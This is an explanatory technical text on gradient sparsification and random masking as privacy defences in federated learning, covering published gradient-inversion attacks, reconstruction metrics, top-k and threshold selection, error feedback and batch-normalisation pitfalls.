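# Gradient sparsification and masking as a privacy defence in federated learning

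## How shared gradients reveal training data

In federated learning, many phones, hospitals or companies train one model together without pooling their data. Each participant instead sends gradients to a server. Gradient sparsification limits what a participant gives away by setting a fraction of the numbers in each gradient to zero before it is sent. Engineers first did this to save bandwidth. It became a privacy defence after researchers showed that a gradient can hold enough information to rebuild the photograph or sentence it was computed from.

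An attack on a sparsified gradient may produce only a grey smear because the zeros removed the information needed to reconstruct the image. But the information could still be there, and the attack could have failed because the attacker's program treated the zeros as real measurements and searched for the wrong image. The result looks the same in both cases, so a failed attack is not enough to establish that the defence works. Telling the two apart requires knowing how reconstruction works when the client sends the full gradient.

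### A round of federated learning

McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) named federated learning and set out its usual procedure in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*. A server holds the current model, a long list of adjustable numbers called parameters or weights. In each round, the server sends the model to a random fraction of the participating devices, called clients. Each chosen client runs the model on its own data, works out how the parameters should change, and sends the change back. The server averages the changes, counting those from clients with more data more heavily, and starts the next round from the updated model.

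The change comes from a gradient. Training needs a loss, a single number that measures how badly the model does on some examples. The gradient of the loss has one entry per parameter, equal to the rate at which the loss would rise if that parameter went up slightly. Moving every parameter a small step against its entry lowers the loss, and the learning rate $\eta$ sets the size of the step. One of the test models of McMahan and colleagues has 1,663,370 parameters and classifies 784-pixel images of handwritten digits, so the gradient from one image has about two thousand entries per pixel.

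In the simplest version, FedSGD, client $k$ computes one gradient $g_k$ over all its $n_k$ examples and sends it. With $n$ examples in total, the server then updates the parameters $w$:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\, g_k$$

The other common version, federated averaging or FedAvg, lets the client take several steps on its own before it reports. A client with 600 examples that works through them five times in mini-batches of 50 takes 60 steps, and sends the parameters it ends up with. The server knows where the client started, so it can subtract and divide by the learning rate:

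$$\frac{w_t - w_{t+1}^k}{\eta} = g^{(1)} + g^{(2)} + \dots + g^{(U)}$$

For a single step ($U=1$), this conversion returns the gradient itself, and the attack in *A Framework for Evaluating Gradient Leakage Attacks in Federated Learning* (Wei, Liu and colleagues, 2020) begins with it. After 60 steps, the server has only the sum of 60 gradients, and all but the first come from intermediate models that it never saw. McMahan and colleagues introduced local steps to cut the number of communication rounds, which fell by a factor of 10 to 100 in their tests, and any obstacle to an attacker was a by-product.

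Their paper argued that federated learning helps privacy because an update can never contain more information than the data and will usually contain much less. But a footnote gave a counterexample in which a text model's input is a list of which words occur, so the non-zero entries of the gradient show exactly which words the user typed.

### Two kinds of server

Research on these attacks usually assumes one of two kinds of server. An honest-but-curious server follows the protocol but studies the updates that clients return. In *Inverting Gradients*, Geiping, Bauermeister and colleagues (2020) allow such a server to store and process each client's update separately, but not to redesign the model to suit the attack or send parameters other than the true shared ones. A malicious server breaks these limits to make the gradients reveal more.

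Researchers disagree about whether to worry more about a server that follows the protocol or a malicious one that tampers with the model. *Robbing the Fed* (Fowl, Geiping and colleagues, 2021) describes the honest server as contrived, because the party that wants the data also controls the model. *SoK* (Du, Hu and colleagues, 2024), a survey with its own experiments, ranks the assumptions that attacks make on a scale from 0 to 5 and puts malicious behaviour at 5. It argues that researchers assume such behaviour too readily, since clients could notice a tampered model. In *Hear No Evil* (2025), the client tries to detect tampering by running a statistical check on the parameters before training on them. *No More Guessing* (2026), a newer attack, assumes that clients load whatever they receive without checking it, but does not let the server change the model's architecture. Which threat matters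 more therefore depends heavily on what the client software does, which varies between deployments.

Someone other than the server could also read the update. Wei and colleagues consider an intruder on the client's device who copies the update before it is sent, which a secure connection to the server would not prevent.

### Exact recovery at a fully connected layer

The oldest way to recover training data from shared gradients requires only division. In *Privacy-Preserving Deep Learning via Additively Homomorphic Encryption*, Phong, Aono and colleagues (2017) pointed out that Shokri and Shmatikov's earlier system for collaborative training could leak local data to an honest-but-curious server, even though it shared only a subset of its parameters in each round.

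Take a fully connected layer, in which every output depends on every input. Output $i$ is

$$y_i = \sum_m W_{im}\, x_m + b_i$$

where $x$ is the input, $W$ the weights and $b$ the biases. Write $d_i = \partial L / \partial y_i$ for the output error, the rate at which the loss $L$ changes with that output. Raising the bias $b_i$ by some amount raises $y_i$ by the same amount, so the gradient for the bias is $d_i$. Raising the weight $W_{im}$ moves $y_i$ in proportion to $x_m$, so the gradient for that weight is $d_i x_m$. Over the whole layer,

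$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial b} = d, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial W} = d\,x^{\top}$$

The weight gradient is the outer product of the output error and the input, which means that every row is a copy of the input multiplied by one number. The bias gradient gives that number. For any row with $d_i \neq 0$,

$$x_m = \frac{\partial L/\partial W_{im}}{\partial L/\partial b_i}$$

Suppose the input is (0.2, 0.7, 0.5) and the output error in one row is −0.4. The client sends gradients of (−0.08, −0.28, −0.20) for the weights in that row and −0.4 for the bias. Dividing the weight gradients by the bias gradient gives the input exactly, and the same division works for any other row with a non-zero error.

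If the layer comes first in the network, $x$ is the private example. Geiping and colleagues proved that the example can also be recovered when the layer is deeper in the network, provided that every layer before it is fully connected. Image classifiers usually begin with convolutional layers and end with a fully connected one. At that final layer, the division gives the features that the earlier layers extracted from the image, and the attacker still has to reconstruct the image from them.

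Batches spoil the arithmetic, at least partly. The client adds up (or averages) the gradients of all its examples $x_j$, so that dividing row $i$ gives a weighted mixture:

$$\frac{\sum_j d_{ij}\, x_j}{\sum_j d_{ij}}$$

But many networks use ReLU, a function that leaves positive values unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. If a neuron outputs zero for an example, that example contributes nothing to the neuron's row of the gradient. When only one example in the batch activates the neuron, the row's gradient comes from that example alone and the division is exact again. Boenisch, Dziedzic and colleagues (2021) measured how often this happens by chance in *When the Curious Abandon Honesty*. With batches of 100 images and a first layer of 1,000 randomly weighted neurons, an honest-but-curious server could extract, with zero error, 4 to 6% of the images in MNIST (handwritten digits), 20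 to 26% in CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs) and 20 to 22% in ImageNet (larger photographs).

A malicious server can make it more likely that only one image in a batch activates a given neuron. The "trap weights" of Boenisch and colleagues make the negative weights in each row larger in magnitude than the positive ones, so that few inputs activate each neuron. On ImageNet, this raised the share of perfectly extracted images from 21.8% to 45.7%. Fowl and colleagues insert a layer in which every neuron measures the same quantity, such as brightness, and activates above its own threshold. Subtracting the gradients of two neighbouring neurons leaves only the contribution of images whose brightness falls between their thresholds. If there is only one such image, the server can recover it exactly. With 156 thresholds, the server can expect to recover more than half of a batch of 64 images.

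### Scoring a reconstruction

Division either returns the input or it doesn't. Most other attacks return an approximation, and researchers score it against the original with four measures.

Mean squared error (MSE) is the average squared difference between corresponding pixels. Peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) puts the same quantity on a logarithmic scale, in decibels: for pixel values between 0 and 1,

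$$\mathrm{PSNR} = -10 \log_{10} \mathrm{MSE}$$

so 20 dB means a typical pixel error of 0.1. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares small windows of the two images by their mean brightness $\mu$, their variance $\sigma^2$ and their covariance $\sigma_{xy}$, with small constants $c_1$ and $c_2$ to avoid division by zero, and averages over all windows:

$$\mathrm{SSIM}(x,y) = \frac{(2\mu_x\mu_y + c_1)(2\sigma_{xy} + c_2)}{(\mu_x^2+\mu_y^2+c_1)(\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2+c_2)}$$

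Learned perceptual image patch similarity (LPIPS) compares two images by passing both through a pretrained vision network and computing a weighted distance between their internal activations. Despite its name, LPIPS measures distance, so a lower score means the images are more similar.

| Measure | Score for a perfect copy | What means more leakage |
|---|---|---|
| MSE | 0 | lower |
| PSNR | infinite | higher |
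| SSIM | 1 | higher |
| LPIPS | 0 | lower |

None of these quite measures privacy. Shi, Kotevska and colleagues (2024) warn in *Dealing Doubt*, a survey of attacks, that pixel-based scores can miss leaks that matter in a noisy or altered image. Geiping and colleagues' reconstructions from a trained network, for example, looked better than those from an untrained one but had a lower PSNR. Scores can also overstate a leak. Du and colleagues show reconstructed clocks with a recognisable outline but no readable time, so the attack failed if the time was the secret.

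### Gradient inversion by matching

Gradient inversion in its best-known form is a search. The attacker has the model, because the server sent it out, and has the client's gradient. What the attacker lacks is an input that would produce that gradient, and a computer can look for one by trial and correction. Zhu, Liu and Han (2019), in *Deep Leakage from Gradients*, a method known as DLG, set out the procedure:

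1. Fill a dummy input $x'$ and a dummy label $y'$ with random noise.
2. Run them through the model and compute the gradient they produce.
3. Measure how far this dummy gradient lies from the client's.
4. Adjust the dummy input and label so as to shrink the distance, and go back to step 2.

The distance is the sum of squared differences over all the entries:

$$\min_{x',\,y'} \left\lVert \nabla_w L(x', y') - \nabla_w L(x, y) \right\rVert^2$$

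Here $(x,y)$ is the private example, which the attacker sees only through its gradient. The search holds the weights fixed and adjusts the data, the reverse of ordinary training. Step 4 requires the derivative of a gradient, so the model must be twice differentiable. Zhu and colleagues therefore replaced ReLU with the smoother sigmoid in their test network. They also gave the network random, untrained weights.

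Under those conditions, the attack reconstructed images from four collections with a mean squared error below 0.03, compared with more than 0.2 for an earlier method. It also recovered whole sentences from a language model almost word for word. It was limited to batches of up to eight and images of up to 64 × 64 pixels. In the reported tests of defences, the attack failed once the client zeroed more than about 20% of the gradient, whereas added noise stopped it only at levels that badly hurt accuracy.

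DLG often guessed the label wrong, and a wrong label sends the whole search astray. Zhao, Mopuri and Bilen (2020), in *iDLG*, noticed that the attacker does not have to guess. A classifier produces one score $y_i$ per class and turns the scores into probabilities $p_i$. With the usual cross-entropy loss and correct class $c$, the derivatives are

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial y_c} = p_c - 1, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial y_i} = p_i \quad (i \neq c)$$

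A probability lies between 0 and 1, so only the correct class has a negative derivative $\partial L/\partial y_i$. The client sends the gradient of the last layer's weights rather than these derivatives, but row $i$ of that gradient is $\partial L/\partial y_i$ times the layer's input. When that input is never negative, as after ReLU or sigmoid, the one negative row identifies the correct label. In 1,000 runs on each of three datasets, this rule identified the label every time, compared with 79 to 90% of the time for DLG. However, the rule needs the gradient of a single example, which a client that averages over a batch does not send.

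Geiping and colleagues then changed the distance. The length of a gradient, they argued, mostly reflects how far training has progressed, while its direction carries the information about the picture. They therefore compared directions only, through the cosine of the angle between the two gradients, and added a penalty on speckled images:

$$\min_{x'}\; 1 - \frac{\langle \nabla_w L(x',y),\, \nabla_w L(x,y)\rangle}{\lVert \nabla_w L(x',y)\rVert \,\lVert \nabla_w L(x,y)\rVert} + \alpha\,\mathrm{TV}(x')$$

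Total variation (TV) adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels, and $\alpha$ sets its weight. The new attack also used a different optimiser, the routine that does the adjusting in step 4. When these changes were undone one at a time on a trained network, the PSNR fell from 20.1 dB to 15.1 with the squared distance and to 5.1 with the old optimiser. Removing the total-variation penalty lowered it only to 20.0. The new attack did worse on the small untrained network that DLG had used, reaching 18 dB, compared with 46 for the squared distance and old optimiser. On a trained ResNet, a deeper and more realistic design, it reached 14 dB and the old method 7. The new attack could also rebuild single ImageNet photographs and a few recognisable pictures out of a batch of 100.

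Some of this strength came from information the attacker already had. The method assumes that the attacker knows the labels. Huang, Gupta and colleagues (2021) found in *Evaluating Gradient Inversion Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning* that the method's published code also used the private batch's normalisation statistics, which are the means and variances some layers use to rescale their inputs. Clients need not send these statistics. When Huang and colleagues withheld them and the attacker had to estimate them, reconstructions of small images lost detail and the reconstruction of a single ImageNet photograph became unrecognisable.

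These three attacks have been superseded, and later ones search the outputs of an image generator instead of raw pixels. But their objectives still matter for judging sparsification, because each compares the dummy gradient with the received one in every entry. If the client has zeroed some entries and the attacker uses the same formula, the attacker ends up searching for an image whose true gradient is zero in those entries. The private image is then no longer the best match, no matter how much information about it the remaining entries contain.

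### Several local steps

Experiments appear to contradict each other on how well gradient matching works when the client trains for several steps before sending its update. Geiping and colleagues attacked a client that took 100 local steps on one image and found the reconstruction no worse than after a single step. Du and colleagues gave the client four CIFAR-10 images in one batch and found that LPIPS rose from 0.019 after one step to 0.252 after eight, which means the reconstruction was much less accurate.

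The set-ups explain much of the gap. Geiping and colleagues let the attacker know the learning rate and the number of steps and replay the client's training on the dummy image. They also used a learning rate of 0.0001, at which the model presumably changes so little that the 100 gradients are nearly identical. Du and colleagues assume the attacker treats the whole update as a single gradient, so every further step adds error. They also tested an attacker who knew the mini-batch size, but this hardly helped. After ten mini-batches, LPIPS was 0.143 with that knowledge and 0.145 without it. However, each mini-batch held four images, so ten mini-batches also meant forty images to recover, and it is unclear how much of the difficulty came from the extra steps and how much from the extra images.

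Their cut-off for failure also warrants some caution. They call a reconstruction unrecognisable when LPIPS exceeds 0.1, but they describe the data as still recoverable after two steps, when the CIFAR-10 score was already 0.123.

Exact recovery is less sensitive to the number of local training steps. Boenisch and colleagues show that if only one example activates a neuron throughout local training, each step adds that example times some factor to the neuron's summed weight gradient, and adds the factor itself to the summed bias gradient. Dividing the first sum by the second therefore returns the example.

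Du and colleagues conclude that gradient inversion is fragile in practice. They report that it works only early in training, and mainly on small images in batches below about 30. Their evidence is the most systematic here for an honest-but-curious server that searches for inputs whose gradients match the shared ones, but they deliberately excluded malicious servers.

### Differential privacy, and other things called masking

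All of the evidence so far concerns particular attacks, and a stronger attack may arrive next year. Differential privacy is a guarantee of another sort. A randomised procedure $M$ is $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-differentially private if, for any two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one record and for any set $S$ of possible outputs,

$$\Pr[M(D)\in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D')\in S] + \delta$$

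Differential privacy with small $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ means that whatever the server receives would have been almost as likely without any one person's record. This holds against every attacker, including one who knows the method. In training, it is usually achieved by limiting the size of each example's gradient and adding random noise. Geiping and colleagues regard differential privacy as the only way to guarantee security, but acknowledge that it reduces accuracy. Adding noise provides the guarantee only if the noise is calibrated to the differential privacy formula.

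The word "masking" can be confusing because it has at least two other meanings in related research. In work on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to fool a trained model, gradient masking means making the model's gradients useless to anyone searching for such an alteration. This protects the model's answers and is unrelated to the privacy of its training data.

The other meaning comes from secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that shows the server only the sum of many clients' updates. In the notation of Shi and colleagues, client $u$ sends

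$$y_u = x_u + p_u + \sum_v p_{u,v}$$

where $x_u$ is the true update and the other terms are random masks. Each pair of clients shares one mask, which one of them adds and the other subtracts, so the shared masks cancel in the total, and the protocol lets the server remove the personal masks $p_u$. Every number in a single client's message looks random, and the sum still comes out right. A sparsified gradient is the other way round: the client discards some values and sends the rest in the clear. Secure aggregation has its own gap, as Huang and colleagues point out, since an honest-but-curious server can still run gradient inversion on the sum.

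The term "gradient sparsification" can also be confusing. Shi and colleagues use it for a family of attacks in which a malicious server alters the model so that most examples contribute nothing to certain gradient entries, which isolates a single example. Fowl and colleagues' attack, which uses brightness thresholds, is one of these. In the following chapters, sparsification always means that the client sets gradient entries to zero.

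## How to zero part of a gradient and still train the model

A model can learn from gradients that are almost entirely zeros. The privacy defence reuses procedures developed in the 2010s to save bandwidth. In *Federated Learning*, Konečný, McMahan and colleagues (2016) wanted phones to upload less, because home connections upload much more slowly than they download. In *Deep Gradient Compression*, Lin, Han and colleagues (2017) wanted clusters of machines to train together over cheap networks. They cut the gradient of ResNet-50, an image classifier, from 97 to 0.35 megabytes with no loss of accuracy.

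Researchers judged these methods by whether they sent fewer bytes at the same accuracy. They did not choose which values to keep based on how little those values reveal about the training data, and *Revisiting Gradient Pruning* (Xue, Hu and colleagues, 2024) partly attributes the most common rule's weakness as a defence to this.

### Choosing which values to send

Let the gradient have $d$ entries and let $p$ be the zeroed fraction, so that $k = (1-p)d$ values survive. Take this gradient of eight numbers, with $p = 0.75$ and therefore $k = 2$:

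$$g = (8,\ -5,\ 3,\ -2,\ 1,\ 1,\ -0.5,\ 0.5)$$

Magnitude pruning, usually called top-k, keeps the largest values:

1. Rank the entries by absolute value.
2. Keep the first $k$ and set the others to zero.
3. Send the survivors together with their positions.

The client sends (8, −5, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0). The two nonzero values account for 85% of the gradient's squared length, whereas a random pair would account for 25% on average. In *Sparse Communication for Distributed Gradient Descent*, Aji and Heafield (2017) zeroed 99% of the values but reduced the data sent by a factor of only 50, rather than 100, because the positions of the remaining values also take up space.

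Ranking millions of gradient entries is slow. Shi, Chu and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Top-k Sparsification in Distributed Deep Learning*, measured 0.4 seconds for exact selection on ResNet-50, twice the time their network needed to send the whole gradient. Lin and colleagues instead rank a random sample of 0.1 to 1% of the entries to estimate the cut-off for the rest. The number of entries kept is then close to $k$ but not exactly $k$, so a client that relies on $p$ for privacy should count its zeros before sending.

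A magnitude threshold needs no ranking at all:

1. Fix a number $\lambda$ before training.
2. Keep every entry whose absolute value is at least $\lambda$, and set the others to zero.
3. Send the survivors with their positions.

With $\lambda = 4$, the client again sends 8 and −5. But if every gradient value doubles, four values pass the threshold and $p$ falls to 0.5. If every value halves, only one passes and $p$ rises to 0.875.

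This variation is useful for bandwidth. Sahu, Dutta and colleagues (2021) proved in *Rethinking gradient sparsification as total error minimization* that top-k loses the least in any single round that sends $k$ values. But over a whole training run that sends a fixed total number of values, a constant threshold loses less, at least in a simplified model where earlier omissions don't affect later gradients. In their test on a 6,000-parameter model, the threshold rule trained as fast as uncompressed training while sending about 600 times less data, and top-k was much slower when it sent the same amount of data as the threshold rule.

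Wei, Liu and colleagues (2023) observe in *Securing Distributed SGD against Gradient Leakage Threats* that gradients tend to shrink as training goes on. A constant threshold would therefore weaken privacy by letting through the most values in the early rounds, when gradient inversion works best. They also describe a hybrid method, distributed selective SGD, in which the client chooses at random among the values above a threshold.

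Random masking ignores size altogether:

1. For each entry, draw a random number between 0 and 1.
2. Withhold the entry if the number is below $p$.
3. Send the others, with either their positions or the seed of the random-number generator, from which the server can work out the positions.

Suppose the draw keeps the third and sixth entries. The client then sends (0, 0, 3, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0), which omits both large values. Drawing separately for each entry can also keep one value, three, or none, and with eight entries it keeps none about one time in ten. In a gradient with a million entries, the share of entries kept stays very close to $p$. Stich, Cordonnier and Jaggi (2018) avoid this variation in *Sparsified SGD with Memory* by drawing exactly $k$ positions.

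When the client takes several local steps, it can draw the random mask first and train only the unmasked parameters, or train all the parameters and then use the mask to discard most of the result. Konečný and colleagues tried both and found that masking first ended at a slightly higher accuracy on CIFAR-10, while masking afterwards reached a moderate accuracy slightly sooner.

Under all three rules, the server gets the positions of the surviving values, because it needs them to update the model. An honest-but-curious server therefore knows which entries the client withheld.

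### Layers, rounds and clients

A client can apply $p$ to the whole network at once or to each layer separately. Suppose the first four numbers in the example belong to one layer and the last four to another. The client sends 8 and −5, both from the first layer, if it applies top-k to the whole network. It sends 8 from the first layer and one of the 1s from the second if it applies top-k to each layer.

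Whether a single threshold for the whole network or a separate one for each layer works better for training depends on the model. Aji and Heafield found that a single threshold harmed a translation system with 119 million parameters, whose layers have gradients of very different sizes. The harm went away when they added layer normalisation, which brings the layers onto a similar scale. A simple digit classifier trained well either way. *On the Discrepancy between the Theoretical Analysis and Practical Implementations* (Dutta, Bergou and colleagues, 2019) proved that the guarantee for layer-by-layer compression is at least as good as the one for whole-model compression. In its experiments, layer-by-layer compression usually did as well or better, but it did worse with top-k on small models when very few gradient entries were kept. *L-GreCo* (2022) automatically sets a different compression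 level for each layer, within a fixed limit on the error.

The overall $p$ can be a misleading measure of privacy. Even at $p = 0.9$, a client may send nearly all of one layer's gradient and none of another's. If the nearly complete gradient belongs to a fully connected layer, its input is vulnerable to exact recovery by division. Random masking gives every large layer about the same $p$, but top-k over the whole network does not.

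Some implementations also exempt whole layers. Konečný and colleagues compressed only the inner seven of the nine layers in their image model, because the first and last had few parameters and compressing them saved almost no bandwidth. A client that wants privacy has reason to compress the last layer anyway, since that layer's gradient can reveal the label.

Top-k selects new positions in every round as the gradient changes. With random masking, the client has to either draw a fresh mask or keep the old one. If all clients keep the same mask throughout training, the masked parameters never change and the clients train only part of the network. If each client keeps its own mask, only the clients whose masks include a given parameter contribute to its updates. Konečný and colleagues avoid both problems by using a fresh mask for every client in every round. However, fresh masks expose different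 entries each round, and a server can collect these over several rounds.

Clients can also share one fresh mask per round. The server then averages each unmasked entry over all clients, and the masked parameters are not updated until a later round. If $n$ clients use separate masks, a fraction $1-p^n$ of the parameters receives at least one value. For ten clients and $p = 0.75$, that is 94%. For $p = 0.99$, it is just under 10%, nearly ten times what one client sends. *Communication-Efficient Distributed Deep Learning* (2020), a survey, notes this almost linear growth as a drawback, because the combined update that the server sends back is much less sparse than any client's message.

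### What the server does with the gaps

Suppose four clients have gradients of 8, 6, 10 and 8 for the same parameter, so the true average is 8. Each withholds its value with probability 0.75. The server can count a gap as zero, count it as zero but divide the surviving values by $1-p$, or treat it as missing and average only what arrived. Let $m_i$ be 1 if client $i$ sent its value $g_i$ and 0 if it did not. The three results are

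$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i m_i g_i, \qquad \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \frac{m_i g_i}{1-p}, \qquad \frac{\sum_i m_i g_i}{\sum_i m_i}$$

| Values that arrive | Gaps as zeros | Survivors divided by 1 − p | Gaps as missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 | undefined |
| 8 | 2 | 8 | 8 |
| 8 and 10 | 4.5 | 18 | 9 |
| 8, 6, 10 and 8 | 8 | 32 | 8 |

Including the zeros in the average shrinks the update. Over many rounds, the server receives an average of 2 instead of 8, which has the same effect as dividing the learning rate by four.

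Dividing by $1-p$ corrects this on average. Each value arrives a quarter of the time at four times its size, so the expected update equals the true one and the masking is unbiased. Individual updates still vary widely, as the 32 in the table shows. Stich and colleagues show that the bound on the variance grows by a factor of $d/k$, or $1/(1-p)$, so a single client that keeps very few values may need more steps by the same factor. With more clients, the errors from their separate masks partly cancel. In Beznosikov, Horváth and colleagues' analysis, *On Biased Compression for Distributed Learning* (2020), the extra steps due to masking fall in proportion to the number of clients.

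Treating masked values as missing keeps the average gradient the right size without rescaling. Kim and Park (2024) take this approach in *Random Gradient Masking as a Defensive Measure to Deep Leakage*, one of the few studies that test random masking as a privacy defence. The client replaces each masked value with NaN ("not a number"), and the server leaves it out of the average. If no client sends a value for a parameter, the server needs a fallback, such as leaving that parameter unchanged. In their training test, with ten clients and $p = 0.4$, this happens to about one parameter in 10,000 per round.

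The marking matters even more in their set-up because the clients send trained parameters, not gradients. Averaging in a zero parameter pulls the shared weight towards zero, whereas a zero in a gradient means "no change".

Kim and Park report that random masking barely affected training while pruning harmed it badly. According to their pseudocode, however, the server includes pruned values in the average as zeros but leaves masked values out. Some of the difference could therefore come from how the server treats withheld values rather than from which values the client withholds.

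Neither correction suits top-k. Top-k keeps the 8 in the example every time, so dividing it by 0.25 would send 32 in every round. Leaving out gaps also fails, because clients send a value only when it is large for them. If one client has 8 and three have 0.5, the true average is about 2.4, but the server receives only the 8 and would take that as the average. With top-k, the server normally counts withheld values as zeros in the average, and the client makes up for them later.

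### Error feedback

Without that later correction, top-k can move a model in the wrong direction. Beznosikov and colleagues give an example with three clients and three parameters. All the parameters start at the same positive value $t$, and the best value for each is zero. The clients' gradients are

$$\tfrac{t}{2}(-11,\,9,\,9), \qquad \tfrac{t}{2}(9,\,-11,\,9), \qquad \tfrac{t}{2}(9,\,9,\,-11)$$

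The average is $7t/6$ in every position, which is positive, so training should lower the parameters. But if each client sends only its largest value in magnitude, the server receives three −11s and no 9s. It computes an average of $-11t/6$ and raises the parameters. The next round starts from a larger $t$ and the same error occurs, so the parameters grow exponentially. In another of the paper's examples, the values that the clients send cancel out and the parameters never change.

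Error feedback prevents this by making the client remember what it withheld. Karimireddy, Rebjock and colleagues (2019), in *Error Feedback Fixes SignSGD and other Gradient Compression Schemes*, trace the idea to 1-bit SGD, a 2014 method for sending each gradient value as a single bit. Each client keeps a memory $e$, which starts at zero, and in every round it does the following:

1. Compute the gradient $g_t$, multiply it by the learning rate $\eta$, and add the memory: $u_t = \eta g_t + e_t$.
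2. Apply top-k to $u_t$ and send the result, $s_t$.
3. Store the remainder: $e_{t+1} = u_t - s_t$.

The server averages the messages and subtracts the average from the parameters. The client has already multiplied by the learning rate, so the server does not do so again.

To keep the arithmetic simple, both rounds in this example use the same eight-number gradient and a learning rate of 1. The random mask keeps positions 3 and 6 in the first round and positions 1 and 7 in the second.

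| | Gradient plus memory | Sent | Stored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-k, round 1 | (8, −5, 3, −2, 1, 1, −0.5, 0.5) | (8, −5, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 3, −2, 1, 1, −0.5, 0.5) |
| Top-k, round 2 | (8, −5, 6, −4, 2, 2, −1, 1) | (8, 0, 6, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0) | (0, −5, 0, −4, 2, 2, −1, 1) |
| Random, round 1 | (8, −5, 3, −2, 1, 1, −0.5, 0.5) | (0, 0, 3, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0) | (8, −5, 0, −2, 1, 0, −0.5, 0.5) |
| Random, round 2 | (16, −10, 3, −4, 2, 1, −1, 1) | (16, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, −1, 0) | (0, −10, 3, −4, 2, 1, 0, 1) |

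With top-k, the third value doubles to 6 in the second round and is sent in place of the −5, which is held for a later round. If the gradient stayed the same, the fourth value would reach −8 in round four and be sent then. Without error feedback, top-k would send 8 and −5 in every round and the other six parameters would never change.

In each row pair, the messages so far plus the memory add up to the sum of all the gradients. The model is therefore never further from having received everything than the length of $e$, and training works if $e$ stays small. Karimireddy and colleagues prove that it does. If $\sigma^2$ is a limit on the expected squared length of a gradient, then for top-k

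$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert e_t\rVert^2 \le \frac{4p\,\eta^2\sigma^2}{(1-p)^2}$$

The memory holds at most about seven full-sized steps' worth of updates at $p = 0.75$, and about 2,000 at $p = 0.999$. These updates are applied late, but if the loss is smooth, the gradient changes slowly enough that they are still roughly right. Their theorem, which covers a single client, gives the same long-run convergence rate as ordinary training after a number of steps that grows as $1/(1-p)^2$. Beznosikov and colleagues extend the guarantee to many clients with different data, for losses with a single minimum, and *Qsparse-local-SGD* (2019) combines error feedback with several local steps.

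Random masking satisfies the same bound as top-k, but does much worse in practice when nearly all entries are zeroed. Shi and colleagues tested both methods in 2019, using error feedback and $p = 0.999$ on 16 machines. Top-k stayed close to uncompressed training, while random masking was far slower and failed to converge on ImageNet. Their explanation is that most gradient entries lie near zero, so a few large ones make up most of the gradient's magnitude, and top-k leaves much less in memory than the bound allows.

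With error feedback, the client should not divide the survivors by $1-p$. If it did, the client in the example would send 12 instead of 3 and store an error of −9 in the memory. On average, each round would multiply the squared size of the memory by $p/(1-p)$, even before adding the new gradient, so the memory would grow without bound for any $p$ above 0.5. Karimireddy and colleagues recommend unscaled values with feedback, and their analysis gives this a better convergence rate than scaled values without feedback.

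Lin and colleagues needed further changes to reach $p = 0.999$ without losing accuracy. Many training routines use momentum, which blends each gradient with a fading average of earlier ones, and simple error feedback applies the wrong fading to delayed values. Their clients therefore apply momentum before storing anything, and reset it for each entry they send. They also raise $p$ in stages at the start of training, from 0.75 through 0.9375, 0.984 and 0.996 to 0.999. This warm-up is better for saving bandwidth than for protecting privacy, because the client sends a quarter of its values in the earliest rounds, which are the most exposed.

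The machines in these clusters took part in every step, but in federated learning a phone may take part once and not return for weeks. By then the model would have changed a lot since the phone computed its stored values, and if the phone never returns, those values are lost.

Error feedback also weakens withholding as a defence, because the client eventually sends the small values it held back, added together over several rounds. *Stochastic-Sign SGD for Federated Learning with Theoretical Guarantees* (2020), which combines one-bit gradients with differential privacy, keeps error feedback on the server for this reason and warns that using it on the client may increase leakage. Xue and colleagues, whose defence also removes the largest values, still use it on the client because their model would otherwise lose too much accuracy.

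### Batch normalisation

Some parts of a network cannot tolerate gaps. When Kim and Park applied random masking to models with batch normalisation, training did not converge at all. A batch-normalisation layer rescales each of its inputs $x$ as

$$y = \gamma\,\frac{x-\mu}{\sqrt{v+\epsilon}} + \beta$$

During training, $\mu$ and $v$ are the mean and variance of the current batch. The layer also keeps running averages of both for use after training. Unlike the scale $\gamma$ and shift $\beta$, these running averages are not parameters with gradients, but software often sends them with the rest of the model.

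Kim and Park blame the values that the layer divides and multiplies by. If a client sends its whole model and a zero replaces the running variance $v$, only the small constant $\epsilon$ remains under the square root. With $\epsilon$ at a common setting of 0.00001, the layer multiplies its input by about 316. A zero in $\gamma$ removes the channel's signal, and an unresolved NaN in any of the four values spreads to every later layer.

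Removing the batch-normalisation layers let the models train, but much less well. Kim and Park's solution was to exempt them:

1. Separate the batch-normalisation values from the rest of the model.
2. Apply the mask to the rest only.
3. Put the two parts back together and send them.

Exempting batch normalisation from the mask leaves only about 1% of a ResNet's parameters unmasked. But the exempt values can include the running averages. After a single local step, the server can use these to work out the private batch's mean and variance, because it has the old running average, the new one and the fixed weights that combine them. The same statistics helped the attack of Geiping and colleagues. It is safer to send the gradients of $\gamma$ and $\beta$ unmasked and keep the running averages on the client.

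## What the surviving values still reveal

The fraction $p$ of gradient values set to zero is a poor measure of how much information an attacker loses, because the values differ greatly in size and many contain the same information about the data. Depending on the layer, 1% of a gradient can be enough to reveal a label, a list of words or most of an image.

### Distance from the true gradient

At $p = 0.75$, top-k keeps the two largest values of the earlier eight-number gradient, (8, −5, 3, −2, 1, 1, −0.5, 0.5). Their squares sum to 89, which is 85% of the gradient's squared length of 104.5. Random masking keeps 25% of the squared length on average for any gradient, because it keeps each value with probability $1-p$ regardless of size.

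The same reasoning gives the distance between the sent gradient $\tilde g$ and the true gradient $g$. The two differ only in the withheld values, and random masking withholds each value with probability $p$, so

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert g-\tilde g\rVert^2 = \sum_j p\,g_j^2 = p\,\lVert g\rVert^2$$

Dividing by the squared length and taking the square root gives a typical relative distance of $\sqrt{p}$, which is 0.87 at $p = 0.75$, 0.95 at 0.9 and 0.995 at 0.99. In the example, top-k at $p = 0.75$ gives a relative distance of 0.39, which random masking would reach by withholding 15% of the values.

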